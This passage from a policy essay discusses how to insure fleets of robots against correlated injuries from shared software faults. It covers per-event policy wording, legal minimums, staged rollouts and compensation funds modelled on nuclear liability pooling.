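All three proposals assume that someone can pay. Insurance works well when injuries are independent, because a large group of customers makes the yearly total predictable. If many robots share a fault, the injuries are no longer independent and the total is no longer predictable.

Suppose each of a fleet's 1,000 robots has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 million injury. The average loss is $1 million a year. If the injuries are independent, $4 million is enough to cover them in more than 99% of years. Now suppose a tenth of the average loss comes instead from a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a bad update that injures 100 people at once. The average is still $1 million, but a year with the bad update costs at least $100 million. An insurer that holds enough for a 1-in-200-year loss, the standard for insurers in the EU, would set aside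 the same $4 million for both fleets.

The wording of an insurance policy can matter as much as its size. Suppose one update injures 100 people at $500,000 each, a total of $50 million. The policy has a $100,000 deductible per event and pays up to $5 million per event and $20 million per year. If the bad update counts as one event, the insurer pays $5 million. If each injury counts as a separate event, it pays $20 million. The company must pay the rest, and a start-up may not be able to. The policy should therefore state whether one software fault is one event or many, and whether it covers injuries from a hacked command, since some liability policies exclude losses from cyberattacks.

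Legal minimums may be too low to cover even one injury. California requires a company with driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Cruise's reported settlement with a woman injured by one of its cars was larger than that. A minimum that rises with the number of robots would make more sense, because a fleet of 4,000 can injure far more people in one evening than a fleet of 40.

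Insurers can also look for faults their customers share. If ten delivery companies all use the same driving software, cloud region or support contractor, one failure could produce claims from all of them. An insurer should ask for the names of those suppliers and limit its total exposure to each. It can also charge less to a company that releases updates to 1% of its robots first. If the bad update in the example reached only 1% of robots before the company noticed it, the expected number of injuries would fall from 100 to one.

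A *compensation fund* can cover what remains. If 500,000 robots each paid $20 a year, the fund would collect $10 million annually and need five years to save enough for the $50 million event. A new fund therefore needs a government guarantee, reinsurance or the power to collect more money after a disaster. American nuclear operators already use the last of these. Each buys its own insurance, and after a large accident at any reactor, all must contribute to a second layer, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion.

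Careful robot makers would reasonably object to paying for harm caused by careless ones, so each company's contribution to the fund should depend on its safety record and on how many robots one command can reach. The fund should also recover what it can from the company at fault. Otherwise, the owners of a bankrupt maker could leave their competitors to pay for the harm it caused. But the fund should pay victims first, because someone with a broken hip needs money for surgery and lost wages within weeks. The companies can argue afterward about how to divide the cost, even if that takes years.
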